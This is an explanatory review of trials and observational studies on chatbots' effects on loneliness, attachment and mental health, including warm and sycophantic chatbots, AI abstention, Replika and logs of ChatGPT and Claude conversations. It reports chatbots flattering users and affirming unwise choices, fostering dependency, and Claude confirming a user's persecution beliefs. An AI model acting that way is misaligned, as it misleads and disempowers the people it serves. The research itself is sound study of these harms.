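In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up for a five-to-ten-minute conversation every weekday for four weeks. The team randomly assigned each of them a chatbot with one of five levels of warmth, with or without memory of earlier conversations, and either emotional topics or debates about UK policy. Another 1,506 people, assigned to the same kinds of chatbot, had a single conversation and answered a survey about a month later. Comparisons of warm and cold chatbots within either study are sound, but comparing one conversation with a month of them gives weaker evidence because the team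 did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

Engagement and attachment were highest when warmth was set to *λ* = 0.5 and lower at *λ* = 1, where the chatbot's displays of emotion may have put people off. The team also scored 100 commercial and open models and found that the typical 2025 release was about as warm as their model at *λ* = 0.28, already fairly close to the level with the largest effects.

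### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish *liking*, the pleasure of an experience, from *wanting*, the drive to have it again. The two normally rise and fall together, but a gambler can go on wanting to play long after the pleasure has faded. Kirk and colleagues tested whether something similar happens with chatbots. They measured liking by how likeable and engaging people found each conversation, and wanting mainly by whether people agreed with a statement about feeling sad that the week's conversations were over.

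The warm chatbots' advantage in how much people liked them shrank, but signs of attachment did not. People with warm chatbots scored 6 points higher on sadness at the end of the week, on a 100-point scale. Across the whole trial, this sadness grew by about 2 points a week, and slightly faster at higher doses. Over the same weeks people felt less understood by the chatbot, so the attachment did not come from a deepening relationship. At the end of the month, people with warm chatbots were also 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. When people had a single conversation, the chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect of this kind a month later.

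Because people may report feelings they think are expected of them, the team also tested behaviour. At the end of the study, each participant could leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot. After a month of conversations, 44% said goodbye. The odds were about twice as high as after one conversation, but this comparison was not randomised. People with the coldest chatbot said goodbye unusually often, so saying goodbye is not a simple sign of affection.

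The rise in sadness came mainly from the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. They could have been growing attached to it unnoticed, or they could have felt sad because something was ending. A trial that removed the chatbot from some groups without warning and let others keep it could distinguish these explanations, though it would be less kind to participants.

The team then calculated each person's own trends. For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which the team treats as a signal of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern, a difference of about 4 percentage points. For warm chatbots combined with emotional topics, the figure was one in 11. These numbers depend on a broad definition, which puts a person whose sadness rose and enjoyment fell very slightly in the same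 category as someone in real distress.

Warm chatbots improved people's mood just after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month and did not extend to their lives outside the conversations. After four weeks, the difference in emotional health (mood, anxiety, depression) between the warm and cold groups was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. The difference in social health (loneliness and contact with others) was 0.04 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. These intervals make a large average benefit or harm from warmth over that period very unlikely, but they do not rule out harm to a small group of users.

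Topic mattered slightly more. At the end of the month, people assigned to emotional conversations scored 0.06 standard deviations lower on emotional health than people who debated policy. But compared with people who had only one conversation, the emotional group was about the same and the policy group was better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have taken up time people could have spent in ways that helped them more, without harming them directly. This interpretation again relies on the comparison between the two studies.

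With so many outcomes, some will seem to show an effect by chance. Researchers usually call a result significant if its *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least that large when the treatment does nothing, is below 0.05. Among 20 independent outcomes with no real effects, the probability of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Kirk and colleagues grouped related outcomes into families and applied a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results in each family. The small disadvantage of emotional topics remained significant after the correction, with a p-value of 0.033.

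### Sycophantic advice over three weeks

Steering for warmth also increased sycophancy, so testing sycophancy separately requires holding tone constant. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) attempted this in the fourth of its five studies. The researchers gave three chatbots, all versions of GPT-4o, the same instructions on tone and format. The sycophantic chatbot affirmed the user's views, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned the user's reasoning. Language models tend to agree with users even without instructions to do so, so a second pass removed leftover praise from the neutral chatbot's replies.

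The analysis covered 1,364 American adults randomly assigned to four groups, one for each of three chatbots and one without AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations in three weeks about personal matters, such as a friendship they wanted to end or sleep they were neglecting. The chatbots kept no memory between conversations.

By the end of the three weeks, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. Their preference for people over AI was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) than the neutral group's. This difference appeared early and persisted, with little sign of growing over time. However, participants did feel more understood by the chatbot from session to session, and this feeling grew faster in the sycophantic group.

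People in the sycophantic group were also less satisfied with their social lives than those in the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent as much time with others. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people they knew, which may have raised their standard for feeling understood and so lowered their satisfaction. The data are consistent with this explanation, but the trial randomised only which chatbot people used, not how understood they felt, so a third factor could have influenced both that feeling and their satisfaction.

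Sycophancy had no significant effect on the other three main outcomes, which were feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and having an inflated view of oneself. Satisfaction with social life was a preregistered but exploratory measure. The result for that measure remained significant after Ibrahim and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons between groups within each hypothesis, but it needs repeating in a trial where satisfaction with social life is a main outcome.

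The group without AI was less useful as a comparison because its members completed only the first and last surveys, while the others answered questions about their social lives every week. The reported difference in satisfaction is between the sycophantic and neutral groups, so either the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. The weekly questions could also have had an effect, since being asked every week whether they would rather confide in a chatbot or a friend may lead people to start comparing the two.

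*Attrition*, the loss of participants during a study, biases results when those who leave differ from those who stay. In the chatbot groups, 15.7% of participants did not complete all 12 sessions, and in the group without AI, 10% did not complete both surveys. The team found no significant difference in attrition between groups, but the numbers reported for this test match a comparison of three groups, presumably the ones with chatbots, which would leave out the group without AI. A comparison between sycophantic and neutral chatbots is therefore more reliable than one between chatbots and no AI.

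Nobody told participants which chatbot they had, which keeps their hopes from biasing some of their answers. But participants can easily notice constant agreement, and those who do may guess the study's purpose.

### Exposing people to a suspected harm

Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics on which users were considering something unwise, such as neglecting their sleep, because uncritical agreement should do the most damage there. This also made the trial ethically delicate, since researchers who suspect that flattery harms people need a good justification for exposing several hundred of them to it.

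Giving people flattering replies in a trial is justified partly because they already receive them from ordinary products, without anyone checking on them. A short trial with consent adds little to that risk and can show whether the practice should continue. Researchers cannot get complete consent, because telling people that a chatbot will flatter them would spoil the test. They explain the purpose afterwards instead.

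Kirk and colleagues obtained approval from reviewers at both institutions and monitored participants throughout. A button in every conversation let people end the session and alert the team, and people used it only for technical problems. Participants received educational material on their topic each week and, at the end, an explanation of the research with advice about relationships with AI. Of the participants, 93% agreed that they had enjoyed the study, but enjoyment is weak evidence of safety in a trial about whether people can grow attached to something that does them no good.

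A button works only if users notice that something is wrong. Medical trials also have *stopping rules*, which researchers write in advance. One kind ends a participant's conversations and has a clinician contact them if their depression score rises above a set level. Another stops the whole trial if an interim analysis shows one group doing much worse. Interim analyses need a stricter significance threshold than 0.05, because testing the data five times at 0.05 as they come in gives about a 14% chance of a false alarm.

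If researchers exclude people with a history of psychosis or suicidal thoughts to protect them from harm, the trial provides no evidence about the users who may be at greatest risk.

### Taking AI away for two weeks

The ethical problem is smaller when researchers remove the suspected cause of harm instead of supplying it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the US to give up AI assistants for a time. This design also becomes more useful as AI use spreads, because fewer people are left who could start using it in an experiment, and the effects of long-established habits become more important than those of the first month.

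Zhao and colleagues assigned 306 people to abstain from AI for fourteen days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only about 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

The control group also gave up AI, but for only one day, so everyone in the trial agreed to abstain, installed the extension and experienced a block. If the control group had carried on as normal, the people most attached to AI might have dropped out of the treatment group but stayed in the control group, leaving two groups that were no longer alike. Only the treatment group would also have felt that researchers expected them to change. But because the trial compares fourteen days without AI to one day, it misses any benefit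 that a single day already brings.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. The abstainers also met more people in person and felt better supported, and the difference in daily social contacts widened over the two weeks. Mood, general well-being and time spent working did not change significantly. Some abstainers described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking AI as they had before. Zhao and colleagues infer that practical use of AI can displace small occasions for contact, even when people aren't using a chatbot for company.

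An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is small. If the groups started out equal, a random abstainer would be less lonely than a random member of the control group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The team had planned its sample to detect effects of 0.3 or more. When a study finds a much smaller effect than it was designed to detect, and the result is barely significant, the true effect is often smaller still. The p-value was 0.028. The team did not correct it for other outcomes because it had preregistered loneliness as a separate hypothesis. That is defensible, but the simplest correction for even two outcomes would double the p-value to 0.056, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

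Attrition was higher than in the trials of warmth and sycophancy, and it was uneven. The final survey reached 86% of the fourteen-day group but only 74% of the one-day group. The control failed to keep attrition equal, and it was unexpectedly the one-day group that lost more people. The bonuses may explain this, since people who complied received $80 for fourteen days and $5.71 for one.

By a rough calculation, dropout could account for the whole difference between the groups. This would happen if the abstainers who left were like those who stayed, while loneliness fell by 0.4 standard deviations more among the 26% of controls who left than among the controls who stayed. That gap is large but possible, because someone with a busy social life may stop answering surveys. Zhao and colleagues used a method that assumes the missing answers can be predicted from the available ones. They got similar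 results when they gave more weight to participants who resembled those who left. Neither method can correct for a reason to leave that isn't recorded in the data.

Among those who finished, 81% of the fourteen-day group complied fully, compared with 92% of the controls. The main analysis kept everyone in their assigned group whether or not they complied, a principle called *intention to treat*. Removing people from the treatment group who didn't fully comply would have left it unusually disciplined, with no matching selection among the controls. Keeping them probably makes the estimated effect a little too small.

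Two weeks after the experiment, when people could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. This figure comes from 442 people, or 71% of the original sample, though the paper also gives the number as 433. In the fourteen-day group 76% responded, compared with 66% of the controls. The abstainers reported using AI less than the controls did, but the ChatGPT records that a smaller number of people shared showed no significant difference. The effect may have lasted because people kept some new habits, or it may be partly due to differences in who responded.

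Participants who gave up AI for two weeks knew they were doing so. They may have expected to feel more connected, and so noticed or reported more of their social life. The website blocks may also have cut general screen time. People who used AI for more hours a day did not benefit more from stopping, which is some evidence against the idea that AI displaces human contact. Those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more, which would fit a habit that slowly replaces asking other people. But neither daily use nor account age was randomly assigned, and early adopters differ from latecomers in many ways.

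### A trial that found benefit

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, found more favourable results for Flourish, an app built around a well-being chatbot called Sunnie. In autumn 2024 they assigned 486 students at three American colleges to use the app at least two days a week or join a waiting list. After six weeks, the students with the app reported more positive feelings, belonging and resilience. Loneliness fell in both groups, as it often does when students settle in, but faster among those with the app.

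The effects were small here too. The standardised treatment-by-time coefficients were between 0.03 and 0.05 in size. These describe a slope, so they look smaller than the differences at the end. For positive feelings, the groups were 0.33 standard deviations apart by week 6. There was no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress. The p-values for the six significant main outcomes were all between 0.02 and 0.05, and none would remain significant after a strict correction for the dozen or so outcomes measured. It is somewhat reassuring that the six results agree, but this is weaker evidence than six separate confirmations would be, because a student in a good mood tends to answer all such questions favourably.

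The claims for another app, Therabot, are larger. According to Psychiatric News (2025), its developers trained it on therapy dialogues written by an expert team and tested it on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating, 106 of whom had access to it for eight weeks, with daily prompts in the first four. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* reports that symptoms fell by a clinically significant amount and that participants used the app on an average of 24 days in the first month. People who start with marked symptoms have more room to improve than a general sample of adults or students.

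The Flourish results need not contradict those of the other trials, because the comparisons differ. Kirk and colleagues found that warm chatbots were no better for health than cold ones, but this does not show whether either is better than no chatbot. The Flourish trial compared an app with a waiting list, so its result includes the effects of being given an app at all, such as attention, hope, a reason to reflect on one's week, and perhaps a wish to please the researchers. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these effects from those of the app's content.

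The apps also differ in purpose. Sunnie suggests activities such as paying someone a compliment or having a meaningful conversation, and encourages the user to carry them out. Zhao and colleagues think ordinary assistants remove reasons to talk to people, whereas Flourish gives users reasons to do so. Both could be true, in which case the effect of "AI" on loneliness depends largely on whether a product encourages its users to talk to other people.

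Commercial interests may also have influenced the results. Two of the Flourish researchers work for the company that makes the app and sit on its board, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it. The researchers who collected the data at the three colleges declared no such ties, and the team published its data and code. OpenAI staff also worked on the trial of ChatGPT. These ties are a good reason to repeat the trials independently, but they don't justify dismissing the results.

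Either the missing comparison or the app's emphasis on real-life contact could explain an advantage of this size. To separate these explanations, researchers could give one group of students Flourish, a second an ordinary chatbot, and a third the same activities on paper, with equal attention and equally hopeful instructions for all three.

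## Panel surveys, conversation logs and sudden product changes

The trials described so far gave people a chatbot, or took one away, for eight weeks at most, but many people have used one for far longer. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and half had used it for more than a year. Researchers can hardly assign lonely people to spend a year with an artificial partner, so they study long-term use among people who chose it themselves. Without random assignment, they have to rely on other assumptions, which differ by method.

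### Which comes first, loneliness or use

In a *panel survey*, researchers put the same questions to the same people several times. Each round is a *wave*. Let *L* be a person's loneliness and *U* their use of a chatbot for company. The *cross-lagged panel model* predicts each of them from both at the previous wave:

*L*ₜ₊₁ = *a* + *αL*ₜ + *βU*ₜ + error

*U*ₜ₊₁ = *c* + *γU*ₜ + *δL*ₜ + error

Here *α* and *γ* measure how strongly loneliness and use persist. *β* measures whether, among people who are equally lonely now, those who chat more are lonelier at the next wave. *δ* measures the reverse, whether lonelier people chat more later. Researchers have often compared *β* with *δ* to decide whether use or loneliness is the cause.

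Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015) explained in *A Critique of the Cross-Lagged Panel Model* why this can go wrong. The model mixes stable differences between people with changes within them, the same confusion as in the typing example. Suppose that some people are always lonelier than others, that these people also tend to chat more, and that neither affects the other. Suppose also that stable levels account for 60% of the variance in each score and correlate at 0.5. The model would then estimate standardised *β* and *δ* at about 0.13 each, although the true influence is zero. This happens because a single loneliness score is an imperfect measure of how lonely someone usually is. Their chatbot use provides further information about their usual loneliness, so it helps to predict the next score.

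Their repair gives each person a usual level of their own:

*L*ₜ = *m*ₜ + *k* + *l*ₜ

where *m*ₜ is the average of all participants at that wave, *k* is the person's lasting distance from the average, and *l*ₜ is a temporary departure from their own usual level. The model splits use in the same way, with *u*ₜ as the temporary part, and applies the two lagged equations only to *l* and *u*. Now *β* measures whether people who chat more than they usually do are lonelier than they usually are at the next wave. In the example above it would be zero.

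The repaired model needs at least three waves, because two waves of two quantities provide only ten variances and covariances, too few to estimate its thirteen unknowns. With enough waves, the model still cannot rule out temporary third factors, such as a lost job. The gap between waves also has to suit the effect, since a harm that fades within a month will not show up four months later. And if a chatbot had already made someone permanently lonelier before the first survey, the model would include that loneliness in the person's usual level and leave it out of the chatbot's estimated effect.

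### Two studies over a year

Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in four Western countries over twelve months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* Hedrih (2026) gives the details in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. The four surveys were four months apart, and 2,149 people answered at least one. Half of them lived in the UK and most of the others in the US or Canada. In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents had used a chatbot socially, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

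People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey wave tended to report more social chatbot use in the next. Increased use also predicted more emotional isolation four months later. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is part of a stable self-image, which a chatbot is unlikely to change in four months, whereas feelings of isolation shift more easily. That is plausible, but the isolation measure was also a single question. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and warn against strong conclusions. Each survey asked about the previous four months as a whole, so it can't show what came first within that period. Only 979 people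 completed all four waves.

Life events are the most obvious alternative explanation, and Folk and Dunn asked about them. People who had been through a break-up felt less connected four months later, but they did not use chatbots more. That makes break-ups a less likely cause of the whole pattern, but slower changes, such as a friendship gradually weakening, could still explain it.

In a randomised trial that Dunn worked on, students' loneliness fell most when they exchanged messages with another student, while a supportive chatbot did no better than writing in a journal. This suggests that a chatbot is a poor substitute for a person, but not that it makes people lonelier.

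Zhang and colleagues studied heavier users. They recruited Americans who had used Character.AI for over a month and surveyed them again after 362.5 days on average, between August 2025 and May 2026. They scored three aspects of use: how intensively people chatted, how far they treated the chatbot as a companion, and how much they confided in it. Well-being was the average of six items, including life satisfaction and loneliness. The main results for intensity, in standard deviations, were:

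| Link | Coefficient | Time between the two measurements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intensity at the start → intensity at follow-up | 0.43 | A year |
| Intensity at the start → well-being at follow-up, apart from any link through later use | −0.03 (not significant) | A year |
| Intensity at follow-up → time with people in person | −0.17 | None |
| Time with people in person → well-being at follow-up | 0.14 to 0.15 | None |

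People who chatted intensively with the chatbot at the start used it more for companionship a year later (0.32) and confided in it more (0.28), even after adjustment for how much they had previously done each. This is fair evidence that intensive use tends to become more personal.

The evidence on harm is weaker than the paper's subtitle, *Sustained AI Companionship Predicts Lower Well-Being Through Lower Human Interaction*, suggests. The follow-up survey measured intensity of chatbot use, time with people and well-being all at once, so a low mood could have led people both to stay at home and to chat more. The researchers asked about time with other people only in that survey, so they cannot tell whether it had fallen. Their model also leaves out any effect of initial well-being on later chatbot use, although Folk and Dunn found the link more consistent in that direction. Hamaker's correction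 requires more than two waves of data, so the researchers could not use it.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the timing mattered by replacing intensity at follow-up with a simulated value somewhere between the two surveys. The link with well-being stayed negative, but it weakened as the simulated value moved towards the start of the year. A harm that acts quickly would produce this pattern, but so would low mood that drives people to the chatbot. The effect was also small. One standard deviation more intensity went with only about 0.02 standard deviations less well-being through reduced time with people.

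Of the 1,182 people, only 439 answered the second survey, mainly because 59.5% of the original group had left the recruitment site. Those who returned had been less happy and less intensive users at the start, so the raw averages are misleading. The drop in life satisfaction from 4.99 to 4.41 out of 7 compares everyone in the first survey with only those who returned for the second. The team used a *Heckman correction*, which estimates each person's probability of returning and adds a term for it to the main model. The correction works best with a variable that affects whether people return but not their well-being. The number of tasks a person had completed on the recruitment site is a reasonable candidate, but nobody can prove that it qualifies.

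A quarter of those who returned (108 people) no longer used chatbots. Intensive users were the most likely to keep using them.

### When a product changes overnight

Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether Character.AI had altered its chatbots during their study. That uncertainty is a nuisance in a panel survey, but a large, sudden alteration can be useful because it can create a *natural experiment*, in which something outside people's control changes their circumstances for reasons unrelated to how they are doing. If nothing else changed at the same time, researchers can attribute a sudden shift in people's behaviour to the event.

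One such event came in February 2023, when Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend or partner, removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. According to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), users had no warning. Another came in August 2025, when OpenAI added GPT-5 to ChatGPT after announcing it in advance. Users reported that the new model was colder and flattered them less.

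De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, covering the 30 days before and after each change. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* reports these results:

| | Negative posts before | Negative posts after | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replika, February 2023 | 13% | 38% | 25 points |
| ChatGPT, August 2025 | 20% | 33% | 13 points |

Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), an earlier preprint about the Replika change, proposes that people judge whether a companion is still the same one by its personality and memory. If so, users who lost one intimate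 feature could feel that they had lost the whole companion.

These percentages describe posts, not people. Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts a month, 130 of them negative. If the unhappy users start posting four times as often and nobody else changes, negative posts rise from 13% to 37% without any more users becoming unhappy. News reports may also bring in outsiders. More posting by already unhappy users is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because many posts mourn a companion, and users who were only grumbling before had no reason to do that. Tracking the same accounts before and after the change would show how many people were affected.

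A share can also remain small after a large relative increase. *Alignment Is Not Enough* reports that after the Replika change, posts related to mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts on the app's forum, a fivefold increase. De Freitas cautions that his team measured language and made no clinical assessment, and that Reddit attracts unusually keen users. He expects average users to react in the same direction but less strongly.

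Users may have been grieving, or just annoyed at a worse product. In a separate survey, reported in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the same researchers asked Replika users how they would feel about losing various things. Users expected to be about as disappointed at losing their companion as at losing a favourite app, brand or car, but they expected to mourn the companion more. They expected to mourn only a pet more than the companion. This supports the idea that users were really attached to their companions, though people are often poor at predicting their own grief.

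The two events show what happens when people lose something they have become attached to. They do not establish that the attachment harmed anyone while it lasted, and De Freitas says it can provide real support. The trial in which people gave up AI for two weeks doesn't settle this either, because most of them had used ChatGPT for practical tasks. The ChatGPT change also complicates matters for developers. Earlier trials give some reason to welcome a less sycophantic chatbot, but OpenAI hurt users who had grown fond of ChatGPT's old manner when it made that change.

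### Replika users and their matches

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, compared people before and after they took up Replika. The team, led from Aalto University in Finland, presented the study at the CHI conference in 2026. Its method had four steps:

1. They searched the main Replika forum on Reddit from January 2023 to February 2025 for people who wrote "my Replika" or "my Rep", and found 3,451.
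2. They treated each person's first post in any Replika forum as the start of use, and collected everything that person had written on Reddit in the year before and the year after.
3. They matched these people with three control groups: users of forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, users of forums about voice assistants, and people who posted about films or cute animals but not about AI. A statistical model estimated how likely each person was to be a Replika user, given their earlier activity, vocabulary and signs of distress. The team then compared only people with similar estimates, which left 1,984 Replika users.
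4. They subtracted the change among the controls from the change among Replika users, a method called *difference-in-differences*.

The last step is to subtract the change among controls from the change among Replika users. If signs of loneliness rise from 2% to 4% of posts among Replika users and from 2% to 3% among controls, the estimated effect is one percentage point. The subtraction removes lasting differences between the groups and any trend they share. The estimate relies on the assumption, called *parallel trends*, that both groups would have changed by the same amount without Replika.

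The share of Replika users' writing that a classifier labelled as lonely rose by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points more than in the three control groups. The extra rise was 0.61 to 1.39 points for signs of suicidal thoughts and 1.28 to 1.83 points for depression. The study's relative figures are much more alarming, with expressions of loneliness 63% to 106% higher than among the matched controls. Relative differences become large when such posts are rare to begin with. Replika users also wrote more about other people, which the team considers a good sign.

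Matching made the groups more alike, but the largest remaining difference on any matched trait was 0.23 standard deviations, just under the usual limit of 0.25. A more serious problem is that people have reasons to look for a companion at a particular time. One of the 18 users Yuan and colleagues interviewed had lost his girlfriend and created a chatbot that resembled her. Someone like him would write more about grief and loneliness in the following year with or without a chatbot. If the loss came shortly before he joined, it would barely change an average over the whole previous year, and he would have been matched with someone who had no such loss.

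Using a person's first post about Replika as the starting date causes further problems. People may have used the app for months by then. None of them had posted in a Replika forum before that date, so only the year after it can include posts from those forums, where loneliness is a common subject. Some of the increase may therefore come from where people wrote and not from how they felt. The search also began a month before Replika removed erotic roleplay, so some people probably wrote their first post because they were upset about losing it. A simple check would be to leave out everyone whose first post came in the weeks after that change.

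The interviews help explain how use develops, but a sample of 18 people is too small to show how common any pattern is. Users often started out of curiosity or during a lonely period. Some then gave the chatbot a name and a personality, and a few came to fear losing it. They valued that it was always available and never judged them. The same person could feel supported by the chatbot and also withdraw from other people, which an average effect would hide.

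### What companies can see

Companies can study conversations directly instead of relying on what people choose to post in public. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and MIT, used a language model to search conversations for emotional cues, such as signs of loneliness or dependence, so that no person had to read users' chats. According to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*, the analysis covered over three million conversations, and the team also surveyed 4,076 users.

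A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. The heaviest users reported more signs of dependence, but as in the four-week trial of ChatGPT, it is unclear whether heavy use was the cause.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used automated classification to look for *disempowerment potential* in 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. This is the risk that a conversation leads someone to a distorted view of reality, to value judgements that are not really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. In some cases Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others it wrote a complete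 message to a partner or relative, which the user apparently sent unchanged. Rates were higher than average in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

Researchers cannot convert a rate per conversation into a rate per person without knowing how the cases are distributed among users. If someone has 500 conversations a year, each with an independent 1 in 1,300 chance of severe distortion, they have a 32% chance of at least one such conversation that year. But if a few users account for most of the cases, as they did for emotional cues at OpenAI, nearly everyone's risk is close to zero and those few have the problem repeatedly. To find out which is true, a company would have to link each user's conversations over time, which is more intrusive than sampling them separately.

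Sharma and colleagues also found that conversations with disempowerment potential became more common over time. The cause could be a change in the chatbot, in who uses it, or in what people are willing to discuss with it. Users rated these conversations more favourably than others, so a company that judged its product by immediate approval would be misled.

The word "potential" matters because logs don't record what happens after a conversation. A user who sends a message Claude wrote may save a relationship or ruin it, and may later be glad or sorry. Someone who stops using the chatbot may have recovered, switched to another one or got worse. Logs also lack a comparison group of people who never used the product. Researchers can fill some of these gaps by asking users for permission to link their logs to repeated surveys about their lives offline.

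### Access and privacy

Because companies own most of these records, they decide which questions anyone investigates and which results to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published unflattering findings about their products, but outsiders cannot repeat the analysis on the same conversations or check how many cases the classifiers missed. Some collections of chats are public, but people tend to share conversations they find funny or impressive, and a single shared chat contains nothing about the months before it.

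*Data donation* lets researchers obtain conversation logs without going through the company. Users download their chat histories and give them to researchers, who remove names and other identifying details. The project *AI-Wrapped* (2026) offers donors a personal summary of their habits in return. Donated histories can go back years, so researchers can study long-term use without waiting years to collect data. Some donors have even shared conversations that became delusional. Researchers can also ask donors about their lives, which company logs don't cover.

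Donors are volunteers, however, and can delete anything embarrassing before they share their logs. People who feel that a chatbot harmed them may be especially keen or especially reluctant to take part. Researchers can give donors a loneliness questionnaire today, but they can't go back and give them one two years ago. They would have to estimate the earlier scores from the old conversations, with all the difficulties of scoring text.

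Even with names removed from a chat, a description of someone's job, illness and divorce may be enough to identify them, and it may also expose a former partner who never consented. Mitchell and colleagues suggest techniques that protect users even from those who collect the data. In *federated logging*, the conversations stay on users' own devices, which send out only summaries. With *local differential privacy*, each device adds random noise to its answer before sending it.

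A coin toss illustrates how such noise works. Each device tosses a coin before reporting whether its user has shown signs of dependence. If the coin lands heads, the device reports the truth, and if it lands tails, the device tosses again to choose "yes" or "no" at random. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is true, but if *p* is the real share of dependent users, the expected share of "yes" reports is 0.25 + 0.5*p*. If 30% of devices report "yes", then about 10% of users are dependent.

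This protection makes rare problems hard to measure. If 1 user in 1,000 is affected, the expected share of "yes" reports is 25.05%, compared with 25% if nobody is. A study would need about three million users for that difference to be twice the typical random error. The protection also weakens when a study follows people over time. If a device makes fresh coin tosses every week, a user who is dependent all year will report "yes" about three times in four, and a user who never is about one time in four. After 52 weeks, the reports are enough to tell these users apart. Reusing the same tosses solves that problem but makes it hard to notice when a person changes.

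Consent can also become outdated. A person who agrees in January to share chats about recipes may be writing about a miscarriage by June. For long studies, Mitchell and colleagues therefore favour *dynamic consent*, in which researchers ask participants again during the study. Each request gives people a chance to withdraw, and those who do may well be the ones whose lives have changed most.

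## Estimating effects over years from studies of weeks

Keeping people in a study for years is difficult, and companies will not wait for the results before releasing a new model. A five-year trial might also end with findings about a chatbot that hardly anyone still used. Researchers therefore have to estimate long-term effects from much shorter studies.

Doctors have long had this problem. It can take years to find out whether a cancer drug helps patients live longer, so trials often record whether tumours shrink. Tumour size is then a *surrogate outcome*, an early measurement that researchers use to predict a later outcome that the study is too short to observe.

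### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction. They need two sets of data: a short randomised trial, and long-run data on people whom researchers have followed for years. For chatbots, the method could work like this:

1. In the long-run data, find out how loneliness and reliance after four weeks predict loneliness after three years. These people need not have taken part in an experiment, so a panel survey could supply the data.
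2. Run a four-week trial of two versions of a chatbot and take the same early measurements.
3. Use the relation from step 1 to predict each participant's loneliness after three years. This prediction is the *surrogate index*.
4. Subtract the comparison group's average prediction from the treatment group's. The difference is the projected long-term effect.

If the relation is linear, researchers can simply multiply the trial's effect on each early measurement by that measurement's coefficient and add the results. Suppose that later loneliness is predicted by 0.5 times early loneliness plus 0.3 times early reliance, all in standard deviations. A sycophantic chatbot raises early loneliness by 0.10 and early reliance by 0.20. The projected effect is then

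0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.11

These numbers are invented. The projection is correct only under three assumptions. In the table, *W* is the treatment, *S* the early measurements, *X* background characteristics such as age, and *Y* the later outcome. *P* is the data set a person belongs to, which is *E* for people in the trial. *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) are the outcomes a person would have with and without the treatment, and likewise for *S*. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and ∣ means "among people with the same".

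| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unconfoundedness | *W* ⊥ (*Y*(0), *Y*(1), *S*(0), *S*(1)) ∣ *X*, *P* = *E* | In the trial, who gets which chatbot has nothing to do with how they would fare with either. |
| Surrogacy | *W* ⊥ *Y* ∣ *S*, *X*, *P* = *E* | Once the early scores are known, knowing which chatbot someone had does not help to predict their later loneliness. |
| Comparability | *P* ⊥ *Y* ∣ *S*, *X* | The same early scores predict the same later loneliness in the trial as in the long-run data. |

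Random assignment satisfies the unconfoundedness assumption. A short trial cannot test the other two assumptions, because it contains no later outcomes to check the predictions against.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s that already had nine years of employment records. They set aside the later records from one site, Riverside, and learned the relation from 13,725 people at three other sites. The programme raised employment in Riverside by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. Using the index, they projected 6.1 points from the first 18 months of data, but only 1.1 points from three months of data. The average effect during the first 18 months was 11.7 points, so assuming it would last would have given an estimate that was far too high.

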